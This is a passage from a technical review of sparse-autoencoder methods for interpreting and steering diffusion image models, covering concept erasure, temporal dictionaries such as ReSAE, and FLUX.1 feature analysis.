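Suppose down.2.1 uses one feature with an average strength of 2 and mid.0 uses a different one with the same average. Together they add 2² + 2² = 8 to the sum. If both blocks used the same feature with that average strength, they would add zero. Sharing features therefore lowers the alignment loss whether or not the blocks represent the same thing. The reconstruction loss limits this, because a shared feature must also have a suitable direction in both blocks. Lei and Yao did not train a version without the alignment loss, so it is unclear how much of the sharing they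 observe comes from the model rather than from this loss.

### Does sharing cost accuracy?

Lei and Yao compared the shared dictionary with the separate dictionaries for SDXL Turbo. The table shows the fraction of variance unexplained for both. The last column gives the values Surkov and colleagues measured for their own dictionaries with k = 20.

| Block | SharedSAE | One-step dictionaries, Lei and Yao's test | One-step dictionaries, original study |
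|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 0.403 | 0.557 | 0.212 |
| mid.0 | 0.455 | 0.533 | 0.335 |
| up.0.0 | 0.364 | 0.458 | 0.294 |
| up.0.1 | 0.379 | 0.420 | 0.258 |
| Average | 0.400 | 0.492 | 0.275 |

SharedSAE outperforms the separate dictionaries in every block of Lei and Yao's test, but the comparison is uneven because the separate dictionaries ran for only one denoising step and without guidance. The original study's much lower values make the result even harder to interpret. By those values, the separate dictionaries are more accurate, though differences in prompts, sparsity or the calculation may explain the gap. A fair test would train four separate dictionaries on the same 50-step data. The saving in size is clearer, since SharedSAE has 28.1 million parameters instead of 104.9 million.

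Without the block adapters, the dictionary's effective rank falls from 433 to 187. Effective rank estimates how many independent directions the 10,240 features span, and here it could be at most 1,280. The adapters therefore prevent many features from becoming near copies of each other. When Lei and Yao removed the timestep terms, the overlap between the features selected for a concept in different parts of the run fell slightly, from 0.735 to 0.720. They measured overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number in either set. The small change suggests that most of the stability over time doesn't depend on the timestep terms.

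The selection depends much more on the starting noise than on the prompts. The overlap was 0.811 between two halves of the same prompt set, but only 0.525 between two sets of starting noises, or about seven shared features out of ten. For the one-step dictionaries, the overlap between sets of starting noises was 0.737. Lei and Yao suggest that differences between runs build up over 50 steps, and they average over several starting noises before selecting features.

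### The handover between blocks

A shared dictionary lets researchers follow a concept across both denoising steps and blocks. Across 340 cases, Lei and Yao found that a concept's five strongest features differ more and more from the initial five in all four blocks. In down.2.1, for example, the overlap falls from 0.746 to 0.485. A list of "horse features" from the first steps is therefore a poor guide to which features represent a horse in the last steps.

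Each block's contribution to a concept also changes during denoising, although all four blocks run at every step. Down.2.1, the first of the four, is the largest contributor for most concepts, but its share generally declines while those of mid.0 and up.0.1 grow. Lei and Yao use shares because the features' overall strength changes a lot over time. However, a block's share can grow even if its activity doesn't. If the strength in one block falls from 6 to 3 and stays at 2 in another, the second block's share rises from 25 to 40 per cent.

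Curves for individual features give better evidence. For trains, benches, horses and aeroplanes, the leading features in down.2.1 are active early and then fade, while those in up.0.1 emerge later, and the curves cross during generation. The leading features differ between the two blocks, so the concept's representation shifts to different dictionary features as well as to a different block. This happens even though the alignment loss pulls the blocks' average codes together. It also agrees with the steering experiments of Surkov and colleagues, in which up.0.1 features seemed to take effect later than down.2.1 features.

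None of this shows that the early features cause the later ones. To test that, one could suppress the down.2.1 features in the early steps and check whether the up.0.1 features still appear.

### Removing concepts with the shared dictionary

To select features for a concept, Lei and Yao average SAeUron's score over timesteps and take the top 10 in each block. They exclude features that are active in more than 90 per cent of cases in that block. During generation, they subtract from the block's output

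λ · σ_b · Σ_j g_j w_j(t) z_j f_j

where σ_b restores the block's scale, z_j is the feature's current strength and f_j its direction. The weight g_j falls from 1 for the best feature to 0.1 for the tenth, and w_j(t) varies with the timestep around an average of 1. With λ = 10, the setting for most concepts, the formula subtracts the best feature's contribution about ten times over, unless a cap on the total change applies. Like SAeUron, the method pushes features well below zero.

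For nudity, Lei and Yao used λ = 5. They tested the edit on the 139 I2P prompts for which NudeNet had flagged the original picture. After the edit, NudeNet flagged only one picture, because of a bare foot. On a separate set of 142 nudity prompts, the edit reduced the number of flagged pictures from 59 to 1, while the best of five earlier methods left 16. These are counts of pictures, so they can't be compared directly with SAeUron's counts of body parts.

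Lei and Yao report no FID, CLIP similarity or other measure of image quality. A nudity detector would also find nothing in a blurred figure or a picture with no person in it, so the results are evidence that nudity disappeared but not that the pictures remained good. The published examples look coherent, but they are a selection.

Styles were much harder to remove. Lei and Yao tried cyberpunk, Monet, ukiyo-e, Van Gogh and watercolour. Increasing the number of features per block from 10 to 50 weakened each style but didn't fully remove it. Removal worked better on the prompts used to find the features, which suggests that the selected features partly represented those scenes rather than the style in general. The filter for frequent features can also discard useful ones, such as those for cyberpunk's neon light and reflections, which spread across the whole picture.

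This contrasts with SAeUron, which removed styles with one feature at a time. The training data may explain some of the difference. Cassano and colleagues, who built on SAeUron, describe SAeUron's training data as prompts that name the benchmark's objects and styles, whereas SharedSAE used general captions. The two methods also use different blocks and different standards for success.

Removing an object can also affect related concepts, as happened with cats and dogs in SAeUron. Feature 6223 is among the top 10 features in mid.0 for cats, dogs and horses and is active on the animal's body, so suppressing it affects all three. Removing a horse or a motorcycle sometimes produced a person instead, often with the original object's outline, probably because the early steps had already fixed the layout. When Lei and Yao removed a green truck, the truck disappeared but the green spread into the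 background. The dictionary had separated the object from its colour, which is good for interpretation but leaves the colour in the prompt without an object to apply to.

### Three further methods

Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *SAEmnesia*, assign each concept to a single feature. They start with an ordinary autoencoder, pick the feature with the highest SAeUron score for each concept and continue training with a loss that makes this feature active whenever the prompt names the concept. Removal then requires tuning only the multiplier, which takes 7 trials per concept, compared with 210 for a search over feature sets. On UnlearnCanvas objects, they report an average of 91.51, compared with 82.29 for SAeUron and 94.28 for SalUn. They obtained the SAeUron figure by running its published code, but the results that Cywiński and Deja report average 89.96, which would shrink the lead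 from 9.2 points to 1.6. In a test of removing nine objects at once, SAEmnesia removed 92.4 per cent and SAeUron 64 per cent, but SAEmnesia kept only 60.9 per cent of the remaining content. Similar concepts still interfere with each other. The training labels produce the one-to-one match, so it is not evidence that the diffusion model uses one direction per concept. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) instead lets a concept spread over many features, but trains the codes of different concepts to be distinct.

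*EraseSAE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes concepts from video models. It replaces the usual encoder with convolutions, which process neighbouring positions together. The autoencoder has two branches, one for the general scene and one for the concepts to remove, with separate features reserved for each concept. During training, the video model's cross-attention maps indicate where a concept appears, and the losses push its content into the reserved features. During generation, the method uses these features to compute a new mask at every denoising step and suppresses the concept only inside that mask. This is useful in video because an object may occupy a small area or appear in only some of the frames. The paper reports 34.5 per cent better erasure than the strongest competing method, and 8.3 per cent better structural similarity, a measure of how well the rest of the video is preserved.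 As with SAEmnesia, the researchers choose in advance what the features should represent.

Anyone who has the model can undo an edit to activations by detaching the autoencoder. *PEAK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the autoencoder to change the model's weights, after which the autoencoder is no longer needed. The method selects features that are both strong and consistently prominent across denoising steps, a rule that could miss features needed only briefly. It then fine-tunes the model to weaken the selected features while keeping all others close to their original strengths. On I2P, detections of exposed body parts fell from 582 to 6. The FID on ordinary captions was 41.59, the lowest of the ten methods compared, whereas STEREO, which also left 6 detections, had 54.24. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, 16.1 per cent of attacks still recovered nudity. Cywiński and Deja report a starting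 count of 743, rather than 582, for the same model and detector, so small differences between papers in the final counts mean little.

### What removal says about a feature's meaning

Removing dogs by editing a feature doesn't show that the feature represents dogs, because suppressing a part of the animal or a broader category can remove them just as well. The features that SAeUron selects for dogs are active on ears or paws, and SharedSAE's feature 6223 covers the bodies of several animals. Retention scores help identify what a feature represents only if they include concepts closely related to the target. If they covered only towers and flowers, for example, a feature for four-legged bodies would still pass.

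An edit with a large negative value can push the activation outside the range the model normally produces, and that disturbance may make the object disappear. Setting a feature to exactly zero is a cleaner test because it removes only what the feature contributed. Jiang and colleagues did this in the unmodified model for six features, which they had sorted by the body part on which each was active. The table shows NudeNet's detections.

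| Features set to zero | Armpits | Belly | Breasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | 132 | 283 |
| Two armpit features | 21 | 90 | 194 |
| One belly feature | 102 | 37 | 250 |
| Three breast features | 38 | 52 | 7 |
| All six | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Zeroing each group of features reduces detections of its own body part most, which is much better evidence for the labels than a drop in total nudity would be. But the separation is incomplete, since zeroing the breast features also reduces armpit detections by 67 per cent and belly detections by 61 per cent. The model may be adding clothes, which cover all three. Zeroing worked here but failed for SAeUron's cats, dogs and towers, so whether a model depends on a few features seems to vary with the concept or with how researchers select the features.

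A concept that no longer appears in the pictures may also still be present in the model. SAeUron and SharedSAE leave it there by design, because they don't change the weights. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, tested six other methods by adding feature directions from the original model to the edited one. This often brought back objects and nudity, but rarely styles. For example, after one version of ESD had removed cats, the added directions restored them in 74 per cent of test pictures, while random features restored none. Shi and colleagues caution that the added directions carry information about the target, so the edited model may be rebuilding the concept from that information.

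## One dictionary for the whole trajectory: ReSAE

Even a dictionary shared between denoising steps normally produces a separate code for each step, so researchers have to line up and compare these codes to follow a concept over time. Yeung and colleagues instead give the autoencoder the whole trajectory, so that one code describes a layer's activity at one image position throughout the run. Their method, ReSAE (residualized sparse autoencoder), first subtracts the part of each activation that a linear formula can predict from an earlier one. They posted the paper in May 2026 and have since added a test of whether the code can be used to identify when a change entered generation.

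The main experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 50 denoising steps. The activations are block updates from the cross-attention block in the bottleneck, taken from the prompted run. Yeung and colleagues record them at six steps, about ten apart. Each of the 8 × 8 image positions therefore supplies six vectors of 1,280 entries, or 7,680 numbers.

### Content that carries over

The simplest trajectory autoencoder joins the six activations end to end into one long vector. Each feature then has six directions, one for each recorded step, but only one strength. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) had already applied this idea to the layers of a language model. Its crosscoder reads several layers together and reconstructs all of them from one code. Most of the crosscoder's features were strongest in one layer, and their directions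 changed considerably from layer to layer, though less than chance would predict. A trajectory dictionary also lets a feature's direction change between denoising steps, which TIDE's fixed decoder doesn't allow.

Sharing one code also avoids duplicate features. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder reached a lower loss than separate SAEs for each layer. However, it needed more computation to reach the same loss, about twice as much at large budgets.

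Joining the steps creates a different problem, because content that enters a picture usually stays there. Suppose an activation has only one entry and there are four recorded steps. Some content with strength 1 is present from the start, and more content with strength 2 enters at the third step. The trajectory is

[1, 1, 3, 3]

An autoencoder that misses the new content makes an error of 2 at each of the last two steps, for a total squared error of 8. The total would be 16 if the same content had entered at the first step and 4 if it had entered at the last. The reconstruction loss therefore gives more weight to content that arrives early, and the autoencoder uses its features to reproduce that content step after step.

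Real trajectories contain a lot of this repetition. In the first version of the paper, a linear prediction from one recorded step explained from about 37 to more than 80 per cent of the variance at the next step.

### Subtracting the prediction

ReSAE removes the repetition before training the autoencoder:

1. It normalises the activations at each recorded step, giving every entry a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Call the result a_0, a_1, …, a_5.
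2. For each pair of neighbouring recorded steps, it fits a linear prediction a_i ≈ W_i a_{i−1} + b_i. The fit uses ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights.
3. It keeps a_0 and replaces every later activation with the remainder r_i = a_i − (W_i a_{i−1} + b_i).
4. It rescales all entries of [a_0, r_1, …, r_5] to the same spread and trains one BatchTopK autoencoder on the joined vector.

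In the example, carry-over is perfect, so the best prediction for each step is the value at the step before. The trajectory becomes

[1, 0, 2, 0]

The content that enters at the third step now fills one slot instead of two, and missing it costs 4 whenever it enters.

The dictionary has 3,840 features, of which 50 are active per trajectory on average, or about eight per recorded step. It has half as many features as its input has entries, whereas the SDXL Turbo dictionaries had four times as many features as input entries.

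Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, split language model activations in a similar way. They found that the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80 per cent of the variance in a token's activation, while an ordinary SAE treats tokens as independent. Their method computes a predictable part with attention over earlier tokens and keeps the rest as a sparse "novel" part. It still produces a separate code for each token, so a feature has no built-in time course.

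### What the new loss measures

Subtracting the predictions keeps all the information, because a_0, the remainders and the fitted predictions are enough to recover every activation. It does change which errors training penalizes most, and Yeung and colleagues express this change in one formula.

Let a be the joined vector of normalised activations and â its reconstruction. The matrix L turns a trajectory into its first activation and remainders. It has ones on the diagonal and the blocks −W_i just below it. The constants b_i cancel when one trajectory is subtracted from another, so L alone determines how an error in the activations appears in the remainders. The diagonal matrix Σ contains the standard deviations used for the final rescaling. The reconstruction loss is then

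‖Σ⁻¹L(a − â)‖² = (a − â)ᵀ M (a − â), with M = LᵀΣ⁻²L

ReSAE is equivalent to a trajectory autoencoder on the original activations that measures error differently. An ordinary autoencoder adds up the squared errors at all steps. ReSAE converts the error into a first value and a series of unpredicted changes, divides each by its usual size, and adds up the squares.

The table illustrates this with the squared error of four reconstructions of the scalar example [1, 1, 3, 3], omitting the rescaling by Σ.

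| Reconstruction | Mistake | Error on activations | Error on remainders |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 1, 1] | New content missing | 8 | 4 |
| [1, 1, 1, 3] | New content one step late | 4 | 8 |
| [2, 2, 4, 4] | Too high by 1 throughout | 4 | 1 |
| [1, 2, 3, 3] | Too high by 1 at one step | 1 | 2 |

On the original activations, adding the new content one step late produces half the loss of leaving it out. On the remainders, it produces twice the loss of leaving it out, because the reconstruction misses a change at the right step and adds one at the wrong step. A constant offset adds to the loss only once. The new loss therefore penalizes timing errors much more heavily.

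If the predictions are good at late steps, the remainders there are small, and rescaling by Σ enlarges them. An entry with a standard deviation of 0.1 is multiplied by ten, so its squared error counts a hundred times as much. This helps the autoencoder learn small late changes, but it magnifies any noise in the remainders equally.

### From a feature back to its time course

A ReSAE feature is a direction in the space of remainders, which is hard to interpret directly. To convert it into ordinary activations, Yeung and colleagues undo the rescaling and run the direction through the fitted predictions. If v_0 is the feature's first block and u_i its block for the i-th remainder, its time course is

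φ_0 = v_0

φ_i = W_i φ_{i−1} + u_i

The constants b_i drop out because a feature is only a part added to an activation, not the whole activation. A final rescaling converts φ_i back to the layer's original units. Each feature therefore has a direction and a length at every recorded step. In Stable Diffusion, a feature's time course also depends on the image position, because the linear predictions depend on it.

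With perfect carry-over, a feature with the blocks [0, 0, 1, 0] has the time course [0, 0, 1, 1], so it enters at the third step and stays. If the last prediction carried over only half, the time course would be [0, 0, 1, 0.5]. A feature present only at the third step needs the blocks [0, 0, 1, −1], because the autoencoder also has to represent its disappearance. Short-lived content is therefore harder for ReSAE to describe than lasting content.

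Because each trajectory has a single code, a feature's time course is fixed, and only its overall strength varies between pictures. If a horse takes shape at the second recorded step in one picture and at the third in another, the dictionary needs a different feature for each case, or a combination of several. The encoder also needs the whole trajectory, so the code is available only after generation has finished, whereas a dictionary that encodes steps separately can be read during generation.

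### Worse on activations, better on changes

To test the effect of the subtraction, Yeung and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, the raw-trajectory SAE, with the same size and sparsity on the joined activations without subtracting anything. ReSAE explains 31 per cent of the variance in the remainders, compared with 18 per cent for the raw-trajectory SAE. On the original activations, ReSAE explains 47 per cent and the raw-trajectory SAE 58 per cent.

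The change of loss should produce this result, since each autoencoder does better on the quantity it was trained to reconstruct. ReSAE's errors can also add up when the remainders are turned back into activations. In the scalar example, if the first value and all three remainders are too high by 0.1, the fourth activation is too high by 0.4.

The first version of the paper also reported better reconstruction of the activations, but its evaluation used the true activation at each recorded step to predict the next. ReSAE was therefore given the carried-over content and didn't have to reconstruct it from the code. The revised figures use only the code.

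Whether the loss on activations matters depends on what the missing part does in the model. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ReSAE* for a related method of the same name, which subtracts predictions between the layers of a language model instead of between denoising steps. This method also explained less variance than ordinary SAEs, 78 to 86 per cent on Pythia-1.4B compared with 82 to 90 per cent. Yet when they replaced the activations at four layers with reconstructions of the model's normal activations, it led to better text prediction than ordinary SAEs at every sparsity. When each replacement also changed the input to the next, it was ahead only with 160 or more active features.

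A reconstruction can therefore explain less variance and still preserve behaviour better. But Yeung and colleagues don't report the equivalent experiment for diffusion, which would mean running Stable Diffusion on ReSAE's reconstructions and checking the pictures.

### When the features change

Yeung and colleagues measure when a feature acts by computing how much it changes at each of the five transitions between recorded steps. These changes form the feature's temporal profile. They then calculate a peak ratio, which indicates how far the largest change stands out from the rest, and treat a feature as concentrated at one transition if this ratio is at least 3.

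By this measure, 64 per cent of ReSAE's features act mainly at one transition, compared with 4 per cent for the raw-trajectory SAE. But the measure defines a change as whatever the fitted prediction leaves unexplained, and ReSAE was trained on that same quantity. When Yeung and colleagues used the plain difference between neighbouring steps instead, the figures were 59 and 37 per cent, which narrows the gap from 60 percentage points to 22.

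The two SAEs also differ in when their features change most. In the raw-trajectory SAE, 79 per cent of the features change most at the first transition, which fits the way its loss favours early content. In ReSAE, only 45 per cent do, so many more of its features describe later changes.

A peak doesn't necessarily mark the moment when the model added something, because the remainder is only what a linear formula could not predict from the previous recorded activation. If pictures with a beak at one step reliably have feathers at the next, the formula can learn to predict the feathers from the beak. ReSAE would then subtract the feathers, although they are new to the picture. Each prediction also uses only one layer at one image position, so content that moves in from another position or layer appears new even if the network had already computed it there. Content that changes in a regular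 but nonlinear way also appears new.

### Switching the prompt during generation

The temporal profiles describe the dictionary, and testing whether they also give the right time for an actual event requires a change whose onset is known. Yeung and colleagues create such a change by switching the prompt partway through generation. They take 290 prompt pairs from RIEBench, the editing benchmark of Surkov and colleagues, and switch from the original prompt to the edited one at each of four recorded steps. This gives 1,160 examples, and random guessing would pick the correct step in a quarter of them.

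For each example, they compare the code from the switched run with the code from a run that keeps the original prompt. They average the difference over the edited part of the picture and try to infer from it the transition at which the prompt changed. One approach trains a linear classifier on the code difference and tests it on unseen pairs. The other works without a classifier, taking the five features whose strengths changed most and reading the onset from their temporal profiles.

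| How the onset is inferred | ReSAE | Raw-trajectory SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, all features | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Classifier, five features | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Profiles of the five most changed features | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| The same, with profiles from plain differences | 0.46 | 0.25 |

The profiles give ReSAE its best result, 0.60. The raw-trajectory SAE performs at chance because its profiles point to the first transition in at least 98 per cent of examples, regardless of when the switch took place. As a control, Yeung and colleagues used the edited prompt from the first step, so that every difference was present from the beginning. ReSAE correctly placed the onset at the first transition in 260 of the 290 pairs.

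Yeung and colleagues got the 0.60 from a different profile analysis than the one they had specified in advance. The pre-specified analysis weighted five features by their contribution to the classifier's prediction and picked the transition with the largest combined change. With that method, ReSAE was right in only 0.36 of cases, against 0.25 for the raw-trajectory SAE. ReSAE stays ahead in every version of the analysis, but the size of its lead depends heavily on which version is used.

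ReSAE's lead on all features also depends on the dictionary's size and sparsity. With 200 active features instead of 50, the classifier's accuracy on all features rises to 0.56 for ReSAE and barely changes for the raw-trajectory SAE, at 0.34. With 15,360 features instead of 3,840, ReSAE's accuracy falls to 0.35 and its lead becomes too small to distinguish from zero. This may be because a larger dictionary spreads the same change over more features, so that 1,160 examples are too few to learn which ones matter. The lead on five features is more consistent, at between 0.05 and 0.14 in all seven combinations of size and sparsity that Yeung and colleagues tried.

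A prompt switch is also easier to date than most events. The layer is a cross-attention block, so it receives the new prompt directly and its update can change immediately. A concept that forms gradually under a constant prompt has no such sharp beginning, and no experiment shows how well ReSAE would date it.

In this test too, ReSAE's code can change when a new prompt has almost no visible effect on the picture. Yeung and colleagues used LPIPS to measure the difference between the switched and unswitched pictures in the edited area. Even at the 90th percentile, the distance fell from 0.63 for the earliest switch to 0.04 for the latest. Yet for the latest switch, choosing the transition with the largest combined change in ReSAE's profiles gave the correct onset 99 per cent of the time.

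Evidence from other models explains why late switches do so little. *CAST* (2026) tracked how well the running estimate of the clean image matched the prompt in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image-2512. The match rose steeply in the first 10 to 20 per cent of denoising and then levelled off. Sammani and colleagues judged their prompt switches by the finished picture, so their test can't detect a change inside the network that never reaches the picture. ReSAE's test can detect internal changes, but it can't determine whether they will have any visible effect.

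### Comparing the temporal designs

Yeung and colleagues ran the same test on two other designs. One trains a separate dictionary of 640 features at each recorded step, using the remainders except at the first step, where it uses the normalised activation. The other trains a single dictionary of 3,840 features that encodes each step's normalised activations separately, much as SAeUron does. The table compares all four designs.

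| | ReSAE | Raw-trajectory SAE | Per-step dictionaries on remainders | Shared dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onset, all features | 0.446 | 0.312 | 0.630 | 0.347 |
| Onset, five features | 0.396 | 0.332 | 0.421 | 0.322 |
| Explained variance, activations | 0.467 | 0.581 | 0.440 | 0.526 |
| Explained variance, remainders | 0.311 | 0.185 | 0.333 | 0.202 |

When the classifier can use all features, the per-step dictionaries give clearly the highest accuracy, 0.63, in identifying when the switch happens. They also reconstruct the remainders slightly better than ReSAE, but they use 60 active features per trajectory instead of 50.

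The two designs trained on remainders score highest on both onset tests, while those trained on activations score close to chance. The advantage therefore seems to come from subtracting the prediction. After a switch, the original activations differ at every later step, but the remainders should differ most at the switch. Compressing the trajectory into one code loses some of the timing, which a separate code for each step keeps explicit.

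With a single code, each feature has its time course built in, whereas the per-step design has the same matching problem as the dictionaries of Tinaz and colleagues. ReSAE also loses little if a person can inspect only a few features, because with five features the difference between 0.396 and 0.421 is within the margin of error.

Accuracy in this test also depends on what a linear classifier can detect, which may be less than the data contain. Two runs with the same starting noise and no fresh randomness are identical until the prompt changes, so the onset could be found from the complete activations by locating the first recorded step at which they differ. Yet a linear classifier trained on the activation differences reached an accuracy of only 0.51, or 0.53 after the predictions were subtracted. Such a classifier can't easily detect every nonzero difference, because differences in opposite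 directions cancel in a weighted sum.

### Against a TIDE-style autoencoder

Yeung and colleagues' second model was DiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer that generates images from an ImageNet class rather than a written prompt. They ran 25 denoising steps and recorded the update from the 14th of 28 blocks at five of them. They compared ReSAE with an autoencoder modeled on TIDE, Huang and colleagues' timestep-conditioned design. The TIDE-style autoencoder has 13,248 features and ReSAE has 2,880, which gives both about 33 million parameters. Each uses about 50 active features per trajectory, and the TIDE-style autoencoder uses ten at each recorded step.

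ReSAE and the TIDE-style SAE reconstruct the activations about equally well. ReSAE explains 59 per cent of the variance and the TIDE-style SAE 57 per cent. When each step is normalised as it was in the TIDE-style SAE's training, ReSAE explains 52 per cent and the TIDE-style SAE 55 per cent.

The timing test switches the class label instead of the prompt, at one of three recorded steps. Using 500 pairs of classes at each step gives 1,500 examples, and guessing the step at random would be right a third of the time. A class switch has no edited region, so the test averages the code difference over the whole picture.

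| What the classifier receives | TIDE-style SAE | ReSAE's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Five features | 0.541 | +0.081 |
| Five features, code difference scaled to length one | 0.627 | −0.022 (not significant) |
| All features | 0.509 | +0.293 |
| All features, code difference scaled to length one | 0.536 | +0.269 |
| Only the length of the code difference | 0.901 | −0.047 |

The main comparison specified in advance used five features, and ReSAE leads the TIDE-style SAE on it by 8 percentage points. The two methods tie on five features when the code differences are scaled to length one before classification, which removes the size of the change and leaves only which features changed and in what proportion. Scaling helps the TIDE-style SAE considerably, so some of its weakness on five features comes from how the classifier handles changes of different sizes. With all features, ReSAE keeps a large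 lead with or without scaling.

The last row makes the test look less demanding, because finding the onset here doesn't require interpretable features. The length of the code difference alone is enough to date the switch correctly in 90 per cent of cases for the TIDE-style SAE and in about 85 per cent for ReSAE. An earlier switch leaves more time for the two runs to diverge, so a larger difference points to an earlier onset. Whether specific features identify the onset is more relevant, and there the result with five features is a modest lead or a tie.

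Carry-over was also weaker in this model. Linear predictions shared by all image positions explained 43 per cent of the variance in new pictures, and separate predictions for each position explained 40 per cent. The separate predictions fitted the training pictures better but generalised less well. The best way to subtract the predictable part therefore has to be worked out for each model.

ReSAE has not been compared directly with *TA-SAE*, the other method designed around trajectories. *TA-SAE* keeps a separate code for every step, so a feature can appear at different times in different pictures. ReSAE learns the shape of a feature's time course, which is then the same for every picture.

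### Steering and meaning

Yeung and colleagues tested whether steering with ReSAE's features produces better edits, as it might if ReSAE separates the model's own concepts better than other designs. For all 296 RIEBench pairs, they took the difference between the two runs' codes, decoded it into a time course, and added it to the edited region. They compared methods at strengths that changed the picture by the same LPIPS distance. At a distance of 0.25, ReSAE raised the CLIP similarity to the edited prompt by 0.337. Adding the difference between the two runs' average activations, without any dictionary, raised it by 0.319. Per-step dictionaries trained on the original activations did best, raising it by 0.387.

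Almost all of these differences are within the margin of error, and Yeung and colleagues conclude that the steering results don't distinguish between the designs. In the paper's first version, ReSAE had the highest ratio of similarity gain to change in the picture, 0.69 against 0.45 for the next best. But the methods had changed the pictures by very different amounts, and the gains were small compared with their uncertainty.

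The codes can indicate when the prompt changed, but they contain little information about how it changed. Yeung and colleagues tried to use five features to identify which of the nine PIEBench edit categories, such as a change of object or style, a pair belonged to. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, ReSAE scored 0.51 and the raw-trajectory SAE 0.55. The activations themselves scored only 0.57, so they held little information about the category, and ReSAE's five features captured almost none of it.

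The direct evidence about what the features mean is a few examples. The pictures that most strongly activate one early feature all have a woman as the main subject. A middle feature responds to the fronts of houses with a lawn or driveway, and a late one responds to necklaces on display busts. Yeung and colleagues chose these three from a ranking, and they acknowledge that the late one is the only one of eight shortlisted late features whose top pictures share an object. Six of the eight are active mostly at the border of the picture. They do not report how many of the 3,840 features a person can name.

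Late features may be hard to name because they describe fine texture, which isn't obvious from their top pictures, or because the rescaling has magnified noise. The choice of layer could also contribute, because the bottleneck has only 64 positions and much of the fine detail bypasses it through the skip connections. Yeung and colleagues studied one layer in each of the two models, so they can't separate these explanations.

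ReSAE records six of the 50 denoising steps, so it can place a feature's onset only within an interval of about ten steps. If Stable Diffusion 1.5 resembles the models in *CAST*, its pictures come to match the prompt within the first five to ten steps, and the period when time resolution matters most falls entirely inside the first interval. A feature that peaks at the first transition could belong to the layout, the main object or the style, and its profile would look the same in each case.

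## Large transformer image models: FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5

FLUX.1 has 12 billion parameters. Like Stable Diffusion 3.5, it is a multimodal diffusion transformer, which processes text tokens from the prompt together with image tokens. Its first 19 blocks are double-stream blocks, in which text and image tokens pass through separate weights and exchange information only in a joint attention layer. The next 38 are single-stream blocks, which process all tokens with the same weights. The two main versions of FLUX.1 are schnell, which needs one to four denoising steps, and dev, which needs 20 or more.

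In a U-Net such as SDXL, the text encoder computes the prompt's vectors once, and they stay the same throughout generation. In a multimodal transformer, the text tokens change from block to block, and every block also receives the timestep. Researchers can therefore ask how much of the computation behind an image feature comes from the text tokens at each denoising step. An ordinary SAE is not enough to answer this, but the first work on FLUX.1 used SAEs.

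### Dictionaries for FLUX.1

Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, trained TopK autoencoders on FLUX.1 schnell, mostly on layer 18, the last double-stream block. They used the running sum after the block, whereas Surkov and colleagues used block updates. They trained each autoencoder on 30 million image tokens from 256 × 256 pixel images.

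At first, more than 99 per cent of the features were dead. Fewer than 1,000 remained active, yet they explained over 60 per cent of the variance. Most features died because a few dozen directions contain most of the variation in FLUX.1's running sum, so an autoencoder can achieve a low error by reconstructing only those. Shabalin and colleagues therefore whitened the activations, which means expressing them along uncorrelated directions and rescaling each direction to the same spread. This reduced the share of dead features to below 30 per cent. Rescaling the original entries worked about as well, probably because the dominant directions line up with individual entries.

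Most of the training data came from single-step generation, and the paper leaves noise levels other than pure noise to future work. These dictionaries may therefore miss features that arise only at later steps, as may the one-step dictionaries for SDXL Turbo.

### ITDA: a dictionary made of data points

Shabalin and colleagues compared their SAEs with a method that uses much less compute, which Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) developed for language models in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*. An ITDA dictionary consists of actual activations. ITDA goes through the training data and tries to reconstruct each activation from the entries already in the dictionary. If the squared error exceeds a threshold, it scales the activation to length one and adds it to the dictionary. A lower threshold produces a larger dictionary and better reconstructions.

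ITDA has no encoder and instead finds a code by matching pursuit, which picks the direction that best fits the activation, subtracts that direction's contribution and repeats the search on the remainder. In the small example from the first section, with the activation (2, 1) and four directions, matching pursuit first picks f_3 with strength 2.2, which leaves a remainder of (0.24, −0.32). It then picks f_4 with strength 0.4, which leaves no remainder. Unlike the simple encoder, which overshot with k = 2, this search accounts for the overlap between directions, but it has to run again for every activation.

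Leask and colleagues built dictionaries for language models in about 1 per cent of the time needed to train an SAE, which let them work with a model of 405 billion parameters. Text prediction was similar to that with SAEs or slightly worse on the Pythia models, and substantially worse on Gemma 2. Each feature is labelled with the prompt and token that produced it, but this label may not identify a single concept. An activation from a red hat in the rain may contain redness, hats and rain together, and storing it as a direction does not separate them.

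On FLUX.1, Shabalin and colleagues found that ITDA generally reconstructed activations better than SAEs with dictionaries of similar size. They measured this with a squared correlation, which doesn't penalise a reconstruction for having the wrong scale.

### Scoring the features automatically

To compare how interpretable the features are, Shabalin and colleagues used the vision-language model Gemini 2.0 Flash as both explainer and judge. The explainer received several images that strongly activate a feature, with the active areas marked in blue, and described what they had in common. The judge scored from 0 to 1 how well the description fitted the marked area, one image at a time. The researchers instructed the judge to be very critical and to give vague descriptions low scores.

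They applied this to SAEs and ITDA dictionaries with about 64,000 features and k = 64, and to individual MLP neurons. SAE and ITDA features scored about equally well. Neurons generally scored lower, although a few had exceptionally high scores. The paper shows the scores only as histograms, so the size of the gap is hard to judge.

The scores reflect only images on which a feature is strongly active. A feature for hats that also responds weakly to umbrellas, bowls and roofs could still get a high score. Surkov and colleagues used a stricter test for their captions, which included a comparison with random images. Shabalin and colleagues also noticed a difference by eye that the equal scores don't reflect. ITDA features mostly responded to general properties such as colours, textures and regions, while SAE features more often responded to concrete things such as hats and faces, and covered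 them more completely. "Blue area" can be as accurate a description as "hat", but it is less useful for finding out what the model has drawn.

### Steering FLUX.1

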